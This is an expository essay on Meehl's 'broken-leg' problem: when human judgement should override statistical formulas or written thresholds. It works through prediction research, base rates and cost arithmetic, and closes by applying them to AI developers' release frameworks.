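# Broken-leg exceptions and novel situations: when should people override a rule?

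## Formulas, expert judgement and the question of override

A rule is a decision procedure fixed in advance, either a statistical formula or a written threshold, that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An override is a person's decision to act against the rule's answer in a particular case. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over when people should override rules. Their examples were mostly routine official decisions, such as whom to admit to a course or release on parole. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face the same problem, and some have written down in advance the conditions for releasing a new model.

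For a plain case of disagreement, take a dental school. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, imagine an applicant called Jones. The school's equation puts Jones among the applicants who will do well. The dean's committee, reading the same file, expects Jones to do poorly. Many professionals reply to examples like this that they use both methods, since the two complement each other. For Jones that reply is empty. The school has one place to give or withhold, and whichever it does, it follows one forecast and sets the other aside. (The committee could turn its opinion into a score and feed that to the equation along with everything else. But then the school has a new rule with one more input, and the committee can disagree with that one too.)

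Grove and Meehl add that formulas and expert judgement disagree in a sizable share of cases in most settings. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had already asked which to follow in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He allowed that people should sometimes override the formula, as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema but he has just broken his leg.

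### Collecting facts and combining them

Meehl asked how people should combine evidence, of whatever kind, once they have it. People often mistake this for a dispute about which kind of evidence to use, such as test scores or interviews.

Wittman built a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy, and published a study of it in 1941. Some of its thirty items were highly subjective, such as psychiatrists' ratings of whether a patient's character was anal or oral. Wittman chose the weights from a reading of earlier studies rather than by fitting them to data. Grove and Meehl reproduce the hit rates for five groups of patients, from full remission to no improvement. Averaged over all 343 patients, the hit rate was about 81 per cent for the scale and 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff, who had discussed each case in conference. The staff's figure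 is probably too high, because their opinions seem to have influenced the ratings of outcome. Clinical impressions went into both forecasts, so the scale's advantage came from combining them in a fixed sum instead of through discussion.

A person can object to a formula at either step. An official may override it because she has noticed a fact it leaves out, or because she feels that the facts it includes add up differently. The research evidence against overriding is strongest in the second case.

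Formulas and expert judgement can both be scored by their misses and false alarms. A miss is a case in which the outcome occurs but was not forecast, and a false alarm is one in which it was forecast but does not occur. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, give figures for 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Of these, 561 had one, a base rate of 7 per cent, so a doctor who sent everybody home would have been right 93 per cent of the time. The doctors' own estimates, with anything under a 15 per cent chance counted as "no clot", work out at roughly 160 misses and 2,350 false alarms. A checklist that clears a patient only when every warning sign is absent would have produced a little over 20 misses and some 5,700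 false alarms. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan, and a single accuracy figure does not show that trade-off.

### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois as favourable or unfavourable and counted the favourable ones. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only 1 of the 68 men with sixteen or more favourable factors offended again, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were about as accurate as the count for the men who stayed out of trouble and generally less accurate for those who did not. Unlike the count, they also left many cases undecided.

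Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts a larger advantage. College counsellors predicted freshmen's grades from an interview, a personality inventory, an interests test, an eight-page personal form and several aptitude tests. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record, both of which the counsellors also had. The two methods did equally well for women, but the equation accounted for 8 per cent more of the variation in men's grades.

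By 1957 Meehl could count 27 comparisons of this kind. The statistical method was clearly better in 17 and the two were about equal in 10. In none did the clinician come out ahead. (His book of 1954 had credited the clinicians with one win, but the study's statistics turned out to be inflated, and it should have gone down as a tie.)

Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger count, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, in 2000. They gathered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on outcomes from psychiatric diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms, and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They converted each study's median difference in accuracy to a common scale, where zero means equality, and counted a difference of 0.1 or more as a win. Grove and Meehl explain that 0.1 is the gap between a clinician who is right 50 per cent of the time and a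 formula that is right 60 per cent of the time. (Recht reads the cut-off as five percentage points, but in this example it is ten.) Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8 (6 per cent), and 64 were ties.

The eight studies that favoured clinicians involve no particular profession or subject, although Grove had hoped they would point to an area where experts excel. He and Meehl attributed them to sampling error and the extra information that clinicians often had. The data can't quite rule out a few real areas of expertise that nobody has yet identified, but if the methods were equally good, the 72 studies that favoured one method should have split about evenly.

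When a formula and expert judgement are equally accurate, Grove and Meehl count the tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper to use. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. This is a good argument for a clinic with hundreds of patients, but a poor one for a high-stakes decision made a few times a year, where the cost of a meeting hardly matters.

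Later reviews mostly agree. Recht cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions in which statistics did better in 52 per cent and clinicians in 10 per cent. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of whether someone would offend. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately than unstructured judgement, even when the analysis allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

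Sanders and colleagues found 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors' judgement in medicine, and the rules were seldom superior, which is awkward for the case for formulas. In 36 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, though in nine of these the rule raised fewer false alarms. In eight the rule missed more, and fewer false alarms made up for this in only two. In the remaining two the rule missed less but raised more false alarms. The evidence is not strong (27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts), but the most common flaw would probably have helped the rules, so it is unlikely to explain their poor results.

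This may be because in 33 of the 46 comparisons the doctors had recorded their findings in a structured way, often on a form that could include the rule's own variables. They may therefore have already been judging almost as systematically as the rule. Sanders and colleagues think that doctors and rules mostly differed in their threshold for treating a patient as ill rather than sending them home. Either way, experts compare better with rules in medicine than the 1957 tally suggests.

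*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that psychologists have seldom checked the accuracy of probabilities, such as how likely someone is to be ill. A yes-or-no forecast of whether the person is ill is easier to score, but anyone who has to weigh a small chance of a very bad outcome needs the probability.

### What makes a comparison fair

Grove and his colleagues left out studies in which the clinicians and the formula had judged different people, because one of them might have had easier cases. They also left out comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement while the formula had to give an answer every time. Clinicians could have more information than the formula, and in most of the studies they did, but studies in which each had information the other lacked were excluded. Sanders and colleagues added that the rule must be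 tested on patients other than those used to derive it, since a formula looks good on the data it was derived from.

Stories about successful overrides fail nearly all of these tests. The person telling the story chose the case, could have left it unreported, and usually did not count the times the rule would have been right.

Recht's conditions are more basic. The question must have a short list of possible answers, the facts must be in a form that a machine can read, and everyone must agree to judge the methods by their average score over many cases. Once they agree to that, he argues, statistics wins almost by definition. The proof is short. Put all cases with the same recorded facts into one group, and let $q$ be the share of the group in which the outcome occurs. A forecaster who goes only by those facts has to give the whole group the same probability, $p$. Suppose the penalty for each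 forecast is the squared distance between $p$ and what happened, with 1 for "occurred" and 0 for "did not" (statisticians call this the Brier score). The average penalty for the group is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero when $p = q$ and grows as the forecast moves away from $q$. So the best forecast is the group's frequency, $q$, and even a brilliant expert with the same facts can only match it.

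The proof has two weaknesses. Nobody knows $q$ for cases that haven't happened yet, so the formula has to use an estimate from past cases, assuming that future ones will resemble them. The proof also applies only to a forecaster who sees nothing beyond the recorded facts.

Some critics object to applying group averages to individuals at all. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Allport thought the pattern of that person's own life determines whether he will reoffend. Bradford Hill, an early champion of randomised trials in medicine, answered this kind of objection in 1952. He argued that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past patients are no guide either, so the objection rules out the clinical method as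 well as the statistical one.

Grove and Meehl argue that making a decision only once is no reason by itself to ignore the odds. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers, one with five live rounds and one empty chamber, the other with one round and five empty chambers. He would care very much which one he picked up. Their argument seems right, but the example assumes he knows how many rounds are in each gun.

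### Written thresholds

Recht, following Meehl, separates mechanical rules from actuarial ones. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step procedure that turns facts into a decision, and an actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on the rates of past outcomes. The income limit for a tax credit is mechanical but not actuarial. So is the Pennsylvania parole timetable that *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes. Prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more came up for parole after serving half the maximum, and officials could apply that rule without any statistics on who reoffends.

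The rules that AI companies have written for themselves are of this type. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on what safeguards its "frontier" models, the most capable of the day, need before it trains them further or releases them. The policy names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests the model against these thresholds and then makes a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom and with what safeguards. The developer can override its framework by releasing a model when the framework prohibits release, or by holding one back when the framework permits release.

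A written threshold of this sort, unlike a fitted formula, isn't based on a record of past outcomes. No developer has data on several hundred releases, some above the line and some below, with the harm that followed each. People chose the line by reasoning about what could go wrong. Some of the mechanical methods in the 136 studies were just as crude, down to a single cut-off that someone may have picked arbitrarily, but researchers had checked those cut-offs against actual outcomes and could report how often each one was wrong. Nobody can yet do that for a capability threshold, so Meehl's evidence is a reason to distrust a committee's feeling that this model is different, but much weaker support for where the company drew its line.

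## Meehl's broken leg and what makes a real exception

In Meehl's 1957 example, a sociologist has a formula for predicting who will go to the cinema on a given evening, and for a certain Professor X it gives a probability of .90. Then the sociologist learns that Professor X has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stand by the .90 after that. (The details vary with the telling. In Meehl's 1954 book, as Recht recounts, the man is Professor Glotz, who goes on 90 per cent of Fridays. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had lowered the figure to .84 and put the professor in a hip cast.)

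A broken-leg exception like this is a case with a rare, plainly observable fact that the rule omits and that almost certainly reverses the rule's prediction. People who override a rule generally believe they have found one, but they may have found a spurious exception, a case that looks special even though the rule would have been at least as reliable there as usual. The two can feel exactly alike to the person deciding, so Meehl looked for features that distinguish them before anyone knows the outcome.

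### Why the formula omits the leg

The sociologist had built and tested the formula on 750 people, none of whom had a broken leg. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg on any given evening, a sample of 750 has a 47 per cent chance of including nobody with one. Even if the sample had included one man with a broken leg who stayed at home, that would have been very weak evidence that broken legs matter, because about one in ten people with Professor X's profile stay at home anyway.

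The sociologist can still use the fact, because a broken leg is one of many immobilising injuries, and a trip to the cinema is one of many outings that require a person to get about. Everyone has ample experience of how such injuries affect such outings. Grove and Meehl note that this experience isn't tied to any particular question, such as who goes to the cinema. The sociologist is relying on this much larger body of experience instead of a sample of 750 that contains no information about legs.

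The sociologist needs no insight into Professor X, and needn't even have met him, because a broken leg would keep almost anyone at home. The example therefore doesn't show that insight into the individual beats statistics, though it is easy to read it that way.

### Four features of a good reason

Meehl picked out four features of the broken leg. It is an objective fact. Its link with the outcome is nearly perfect. That link holds whatever else is true of the person (statisticians would say there are no interactions). And forecasting the outcome from the fact requires no doubtful theory.

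Meehl contrasted the broken-leg case with that of a psychiatric patient, also called Jones, whose clinician rejects the formula because of an inference about a "mother-figure", someone to whom the patient supposedly reacts as he once did to his mother. For example, the formula might predict that Jones will do well in therapy, while the clinician thinks Jones will do badly because he sees his therapist as a mother-figure.

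A doctor can settle whether a leg is broken with an X-ray. Jones's clinician has only some remarks, perhaps a dream, and a certain manner towards the therapist, and the mother-figure is an interpretation of them. Ruling out all interpretations would be too strict because, as Dawes and colleagues point out, someone has already perceived and coded virtually everything that goes into a statistical formula. A fairer test is whether a second clinician, given the same notes but not the first one's opinion, would also find a mother-figure.

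The link with the outcome is weaker too. Let $b$ be the formula's probability, $r$ the chance that the alleged fact is true, and $s$ the share of people with that fact for whom the formula's prediction comes true anyway. Then, roughly,

$$P = (1-r)\,b + r\,s.$$

If the news about Professor X's leg is 99 per cent reliable, and 2 per cent of people with a freshly broken leg still go to the cinema, the probability that he goes drops from 90 per cent to about 3. If the formula gives Jones a 75 per cent chance of doing well, the clinician is right about the mother-figure 70 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of patients with one do well anyway, his chance drops only to about 65 per cent. These numbers are invented. The clinician may have learned something real about Jones, but the best forecast is still that he will do well.

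The effect of one fact can also depend on others. A broken leg keeps a professor at home whether he is shy or sociable, but the effect of a mother-figure presumably depends on what the mother was like. A patient who adored her might stay in therapy longer and work harder at it. So the clinician has to get a whole combination of facts right, and there are fewer past cases of the combination than of any one fact in it.

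Clinicians agree about broken legs wherever they trained, but the step from a mother-figure to a bad outcome comes from psychoanalysis, which many of them reject. Theories of this kind are also much better at explaining outcomes than at predicting them. A clinician could use the mother-figure to explain why Jones quit or why he stayed. Dawes and colleagues argue that people easily mistake knowing why something happened for being able to predict it.

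By 1996 Grove and Meehl had reduced the four features to two near-certainties, one about the fact and one about its consequence. They concluded that the usual predictions about human behaviour have neither. Psychological facts can occasionally qualify. Their example is someone who scores 75 on repeated IQ tests, and whose everyday functioning matches the scores, who will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics. But any formula for predicting doctorates would surely include ability already, so this fact would give no reason to override it.

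### Cases in between

Suppose the sociologist has only heard a rumour that Professor X has broken his leg, and the rumour is as likely to be false as true. The link between a broken leg and missing the cinema is as strong as before, but the fact is now in doubt. If nobody with a broken leg goes to the cinema, the probability that the professor goes is half of .90, or .45, so even this rumour is just enough to change the forecast. Still, the sociologist should telephone the professor to check. Much of the practical value of an objective fact is that people can check it easily, whereas they can't confirm by telephone that someone is a mother-figure.

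Suppose a parole formula rates a prisoner as high-risk, and he then has a stroke that paralyses his legs. The stroke and its effect on his walking are beyond dispute, but whether they reverse the forecast depends on what the formula predicts. They very likely do if it predicts burglary through upstairs windows. But in a study of Pennsylvania parolees that Dawes and colleagues describe, the parole board counted absconding and technical violations as failures, along with new crimes. A man in a wheelchair can still commit fraud or make threats by telephone, and he may find it harder than before to keep his appointments, so the stroke is only loosely linked to whether he breaks parole.

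A third sort of case comes from the University of Oregon, whose psychologists used a cut-off based on grades and test scores to screen applicants for graduate study. Before relying on it, Robyn Dawes told the other members of the admissions committee that they would see only the applicants who had passed. He then secretly slipped in any applicant below the line who seemed to him to have some particular strength that grades and scores didn't reflect. Dawes and colleagues report that nobody on the committee noticed, and that none of these applicants got ratings high enough to have any chance of admission. For each of them there was somebody above the line with a comparable strength. The strengths may well have been real, but they weren't rare enough to set an applicant apart, and with a limited number of places an applicant has to be better than the others. (The trial tested what the committee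 would have decided. It can't show how the rejected applicants would have fared as students.)

### "Jones is one of the other 25 per cent"

Clinicians have a standard defence for overriding a formula in a case like Jones's, and Meehl took it seriously. It goes roughly like this:

1. Of patients with Jones's scores, 75 per cent do well in therapy.
2. So 25 per cent of them do not.
3. Jones has characteristics that the formula leaves out.
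4. Those characteristics show that he belongs to the 25 per cent.

Hence the clinician predicts that Jones will do badly.

One might think this is simply a blunder, and that anyone who accepts the first premise has to bet on Jones doing well. Meehl thought otherwise, and his reason turns on two meanings of "probability". A frequency probability is the share of some class in which an outcome occurs. The 75 per cent is of this kind, and it remains true of patients with Jones's scores whatever happens to Jones. An inductive probability is the degree to which all the available evidence supports a claim about a particular case. The sociologist who hears about the leg can go on believing that 90 per cent of people with Professor X's scores will go to the cinema, and also think it almost certain that Professor X won't. There is no contradiction in that, so there is none in what the clinician says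 about Jones either. (Grove, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, counts this even-handed analysis of how clinicians reason among Meehl's main contributions.)

Both sides accept the first two premises, and the third is true of every patient. The argument therefore depends on the fourth, and no clinician can be right about it very often. Of 100 patients with Jones's scores, about 25 will do badly. A clinician who assigns 40 of them to that group must be wrong about at least 15, even if the 40 include all 25. A clinician who can't tell which patients will do badly will be wrong about three in four of those picked out, and overriding a yes-or-no forecast improves accuracy only if the override is right more than half the time. Yet the fourth premise can sound equally convincing for patient after patient, because the formula always leaves something out.

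The clinic's files are unlikely to hold enough patients like Jones to test the clinician's claim, because the clinician will say that it rests on a whole pattern of facts rather than any single one. Suppose the pattern consists of five independent characteristics, each found in one patient in five. One patient in 3,125 has all five, so a clinic with 3,000 files can expect to find about one earlier patient like Jones, whose outcome would prove nothing. The sociologist also had too few similar cases among the 750 filmgoers, but could rely on everyone's experience of immobilising injuries. The clinician can place Jones in a larger class of patients only by using the theory that is in doubt.

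Meehl's solution was to look at the clinician's confidence instead of searching for patients like Jones. The patterns differ each time, but clinicians repeatedly claim "I am sure the formula is wrong here," so somebody can count how often they are right. Clinicians should record each forecast and their confidence in it before the outcome is in, then check how the high-confidence forecasts did. Recht quotes the end of the 1954 book, where Meehl imagines a clinician saying "This time I'm surer" and replies that nobody has a reason to care until they have seen how often such guesses come true. Psychologists don't have to settle whether mother-figures exist to use this method. A clinician who beats the formula when feeling sure should override it when feeling sure, whatever the reasons offered.

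The separate tally is needed because an overall comparison can hide good overrides. Grove and Meehl suggest that most disagreements between clinicians and formulas may have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician may be giving poor and inconsistent weights to the same facts the formula uses. If many such errors hide a few sound exceptions, a clinician who stopped making exceptions and changed nothing else would become less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated exceptions from weighting errors.

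Ten overrides are weak evidence of a person's skill at overriding. Someone whose overrides are right only half the time, and so gain nothing, will still get seven or more out of ten right about 17 per cent of the time. A person who sees two such cases a year needs five years to collect even ten. In the meantime, people can follow Meehl's answer to the question in his title, which was to use their heads when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

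### Can a frequency apply to one person?

If Allport's complaint about group averages were right, it would leave much more room for overrides than this. In the passage Recht quotes, Allport adds that anyone who knew all the causes in a delinquent's case could say for certain whether he would reoffend. On that view, every case has a decisive fact, and the formula is only a stopgap for people who haven't found it.

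Perhaps everything about the delinquent's future does have a cause. It doesn't follow that the causes are there to be found on the day of the forecast. Dawes and colleagues give the example of which old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of prison. That could decide whether he reoffends, and no study of his life up to the parole hearing, however deep, would reveal it. (Recht also notices that Allport, in the same passage, speaks of the delinquent's "chances", an odd word to use about someone whose future is certain.)

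Grove and Meehl think the objection is appealing because it suggests that a person who ignores the percentages and studies the individual will know exactly what is going to happen, a claim its supporters wouldn't dare to make outright. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die of it. The doctor replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. This answer would rightly alarm most patients. Unless the doctor can promise success, the operation might fail, and the patient needs at least a rough idea of how likely that is.

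Bradford Hill's reply to this kind of objection also applies to the broken leg, because "people with broken legs stay at home" is itself a generalisation about a group. Grove and Meehl remark that every explosion is unique, but all explosions obey the laws of chemistry.

Each person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, which makes it hard to choose one. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. They start with the figure for white men of 75. A damaged heart valve raises it. It falls because he is not overweight, has given up smoking and walks five miles a day, then rises again because he has an enlarged heart chamber. Each figure is correct for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough members to give a stable frequency, but stability is a matter of degree, so his advice doesn't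 settle how far to narrow the group. The sample also runs out quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, so a sample of 750 must leave at least 274 of them empty. The broken leg is special because the sociologist can move to a narrower group that contains nobody from the sample and still know roughly what the frequency is there.

Recht instead points out that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that an average score leaves out, and that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. The first point is about aims. A judge who fully accepts the forecast that a dying prisoner will reoffend can still release him out of mercy, which overrides the decision but not the prediction. The second point is weaker because, like the prisoner with the two revolvers, a patient who cares only about her own case still wants to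 know the odds.

### Why not add the leg to the formula?

A defender of formulas can say that a so-called exception is just a variable missing from the formula. Dawes and colleagues take roughly this view. They recommend that clinicians who believe something matters add it to the formula and see whether the forecasts improve, and they would allow even an interviewer's like or dislike of the person as a variable. In Jones's case, the clinic would record "mother-figure: yes or no" for every patient, wait for a few hundred outcomes, and keep the item only if it improved the forecasts.

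This is good advice for anything that turns up often enough to count, and it probably deals with most of the exceptions that people claim. It doesn't work for the broken leg, because there are too few broken legs in the data to estimate a weight. The sociologist could add a clause by hand, "if immobilised, predict no", and the rule would still be mechanical. But Professor X might also be stuck in a snowstorm or under arrest, his wife might have gone into labour, or the cinema might have burned down that afternoon. Grove and Meehl grant that many different facts, each rare, can together affect a sizable share of cases. With a hundred such facts, each true of one person in a thousand and independent of the others, nearly 10 per cent of people would have at least one. Adding clauses only handles the exceptions that somebody has already thought of, because nobody can write the whole list in advance,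 and a final clause for "anything else of this sort" would hand the decision back to human judgement.

Aristotle described the same problem in law. In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. He attributes this to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawgiver. When the general wording doesn't fit a case, the judge should decide as the lawgiver would have if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

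His test works rather well on Meehl's two cases. The sociologist who wrote the cinema formula would drop its forecast at once on hearing about the broken leg, but whoever wrote the therapy formula would ask for data before making an exception for Jones's mother-figure. The test is harder to apply in court. We can check whether Professor X went to the cinema, but judges may disagree about what the lawgiver wanted, and no later event will prove one of them wrong.

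The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer was warier of exceptions. In his 1991 article *Exceptions*, he argued that exceptions to a rule and limits on what it covers do not differ deeply, and that which one we see often depends on the words our language happens to have. If English had a common word for people who can get about, the sociologist could have written a formula for them alone, and Professor X would have fallen outside it. This supports the view that an exception is a missing variable. But Schauer also distinguished exceptions already in a rule from a power to add new ones on the spot. An official who may add an exception whenever the rule seems to give a bad result is not really following a rule.

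He accepted that rules give bad results in some cases. In *Playing by the Rules*, also from 1991, he discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban keeps out some well-behaved dogs that would have annoyed nobody. The owner could let the doorman admit any dog that seems well behaved, but then the customers' peace would depend on how well the doorman judges dogs.

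## How accurate an override must be to pay

The doorman's exceptions can be worth allowing even if he misjudges some dogs. It depends on how often he is right, and on how bad it is to let in a noisy dog compared with turning away a quiet one.

Take any yes-or-no decision in which someone has picked out a case and wants to reverse the rule's answer. Let $q$ now stand for the chance that the rule is wrong in that case. Count the cost of reversing a right decision as 1, and suppose that leaving a wrong decision in place costs $K$ times as much. Overriding has an expected cost of $1-q$, since it does harm only if the rule was right. Leaving the rule alone has an expected cost of $qK$. So an override pays when

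$$qK > 1-q, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{1}{1+K}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, $K$ is 1 and the bar is one half, as it was for Jones's clinician. But suppose the restaurant's owner thinks one evening of barking is as bad as turning away four customers with quiet dogs. Wrongly keeping the ban is then a quarter as bad as wrongly lifting it, so $K$ is 1/4, and at least 80 per cent of the dogs the doorman lets in have to behave, however sure he feels about them.

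### A judge who finds nearly every broken leg

Suppose a rule decides 1,000 cases. Ten of them are broken legs, and the rule is wrong in all ten. In the other 990 it is right 80 per cent of the time, or 792 times. A judge may reverse any of its answers. She flags 9 of the 10 broken legs as exceptions, but she also flags 5 per cent of the ordinary cases, and her choice among those is no better than random. The numbers are invented, and the fractions below are averages.

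She also overrides the rule in 5 per cent of the 990 cases without a broken leg, or 49.5 cases. By luck, she corrects the 9.9 of these that the rule had wrong, but she introduces errors in the 39.6 it had right. Including the nine broken legs, she corrects 18.9 errors and creates 39.6, so correct decisions fall from 792 to about 771. Only 32 per cent of her overrides are right, and if both kinds of error are equally serious, more than half had to be right for overriding to help.

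Each spurious exception has an 80 per cent chance of spoiling a right decision and a 20 per cent chance of correcting a wrong one, so on average it loses 0.6 of a correct decision. Her nine good overrides can therefore offset at most 15 spurious ones, a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent (15 out of 990).

She must be more accurate when the rule is better, because fewer of her mistaken overrides turn out well by luck. She must also be more accurate when exceptions are rarer, because she has fewer good overrides to offset the bad ones. In the table, each row after the first changes one thing, and she still catches 90 per cent of the broken legs. The last column gives the value of $K$ above which her overrides would do more good than harm even at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

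| Case | Errors corrected | Errors created | Break-even false-alarm rate | Break-even $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18.9 | 39.6 | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Rule right in 90% of ordinary cases | 14.0 | 44.6 | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| Rule right in 60% of ordinary cases | 28.8 | 29.7 | 4.5% | 1.03 |
| One broken leg per 1,000 cases | 10.9 | 40.0 | 0.15% | 3.7 |

Her false alarms may not be random. An experienced person's hunches might pick out cases where the rule is less reliable than usual, even when there is no broken leg. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the rule would have to be wrong in about 41 per cent of the ordinary cases she flags, twice its usual rate, for her overrides to do as much good as harm.

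### Rare exceptions and base rates

A judge who catches 90 per cent of broken-leg exceptions and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of ordinary cases will still be wrong about most of her flags if there are 99 ordinary cases for every exception. In 1,000 cases, she would flag an average of 58.5, of which only 9, or about 15 per cent, would be exceptions.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, put this problem to clinical psychologists. They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate would by itself. The judge's eye for exceptions fails that test. Someone who never looked at a file and answered "no exception" every time would be right about 990 of the 1,000 cases, and she is right about roughly 950. (That is a score for spotting exceptions. Her score for final decisions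 is the 771.)

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues confusing two probabilities. One is the chance that a patient with some condition shows a given sign, and the other is the chance that a patient with the sign has the condition. For the judge these are 90 per cent and 15 per cent. If she mistakes the first for the second, she will believe that her overrides are nearly always sound.

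*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when judging clinical scenarios. One scenario involves a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The patient has a 5 per cent chance of a fracture before the scan, which detects 85 per cent of fractures and correctly clears 75 per cent of wrists without one. Of 100 such patients, about 4 will have a fracture that the scan detects, and about 24 will have a positive scan but no fracture. A positive scan therefore raises the chance of a fracture to only about 15 per cent. By the break-even formula, treating the wrist still makes sense if a missed fracture is more than about 5.6 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

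Vanderplas and Vanderplas, however, argue in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors* that predicting rare events produces large numbers of false alarms only when people rely on a single indicator. They give an example that combines three variables to predict something that happens to 100 people in 100,000. The combination identifies 70 of those 100 people and flags nobody else, so all its flags are correct.

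The example depends heavily on the combination producing no false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the people without the outcome, it would add about 100 false alarms to the 70 correct flags, and only 41 per cent of the flags would be right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, using the combination to override the rule helps only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.07 per cent. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to test it on about 4,300 people without the outcome and get no false alarms, whereas an X-ray of a leg can be trusted without such a study.

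### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy rises when either kind of error becomes less frequent (Swets, 2000), so it can't settle a trade-off between them, such as missed clots against unnecessary scans. Suppose the choice is whether to release or hold something, such as a prisoner or a new drug, and a wrongful release is $K$ times as bad as a needless hold. The judge's 18.9 corrections then outweigh her 39.6 mistakes once $K$ is above about 2.1.

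This is true only if every one of her overrides turns a release into a hold. When she turns a hold into a release, leaving a wrong hold alone would have done 1 unit of harm and reversing a right one does $K$, so she needs to be right $K/(1+K)$ of the time. With $K$ at 3, her overrides need to be right 25 per cent of the time when she chooses to hold and 75 per cent when she chooses to release. Her accuracy of 32 per cent is enough for the first but far too low for the second. If she overrode in both directions with that accuracy, at least 85 per cent of her overrides would have to be holds for them to do more good than harm overall. Even if a wrongful release were a thousand times as bad as a needless hold, that share would still be about 68 per cent.

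A one-way override, which lets people depart from the rule in only one direction, is therefore appealing. For instance, an AI company could let its staff delay a release that its framework permits but never approve one that the framework forbids. People whose judgement is only moderately accurate can then do some good without being able to make the most harmful mistakes.

The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the rule is wrong as often when it favours release as when it favours holding, and that the judge spots exceptions equally well in both groups. It counts every justified hold as preventing the whole harm, and every wrongful release as equally harmful. It also assumes that whoever designed the rule ignored $K$. If $K$ is above 4, an ordinary case with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong already exceeds the threshold for an override. The judge could then do better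 than the rule by choosing cases to hold at random, and better still by holding everyone. Her success would come from a misplaced cut-off rather than from any insight, and the remedy would be to move the cut-off for all cases. Once the designers have taken $K$ into account, the seriousness of the harm is no longer a separate reason to override, so the judge needs evidence about the particular case.

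In the Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe, the board made final decisions in 743 cases and granted parole in 84.7 per cent of them. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. On those figures alone, anyone who thinks a failed parole is more than three times as bad as needlessly keeping someone in prison should have kept them all in. The interviewers who advised the board could have done little to identify who would fail, because none of their ratings predicted it. The largest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

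But the failures ranged from new crimes to technical violations, which should not have the same $K$. A judge's overrides could be worthwhile if she recognised where a mistake would do the most damage, even if she couldn't tell where one was most likely. The interviewers did show a little of this ability. Among parolees convicted of new offences, their ratings of "assaultive potential" correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime. A yes or no on past heroin use correlated .45, so adding heroin use to the rule would have been better than relying on the interviewers' ratings.

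### The price of holding back

The obvious drawback of a one-way override is needless delay, and two in three of the judge's holds are needless. If a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless hold ($K = 3$), her overrides still do more good than harm, though not by much. They prevent harm equal to 56.7 needless holds and impose 39.6. With $K$ at 2, they do slightly more harm than good. Hardly anyone can say whether a wrongful release is twice or three times as bad as a needless hold, so reasonable people could look at the same record and disagree about whether she should have the power to override.

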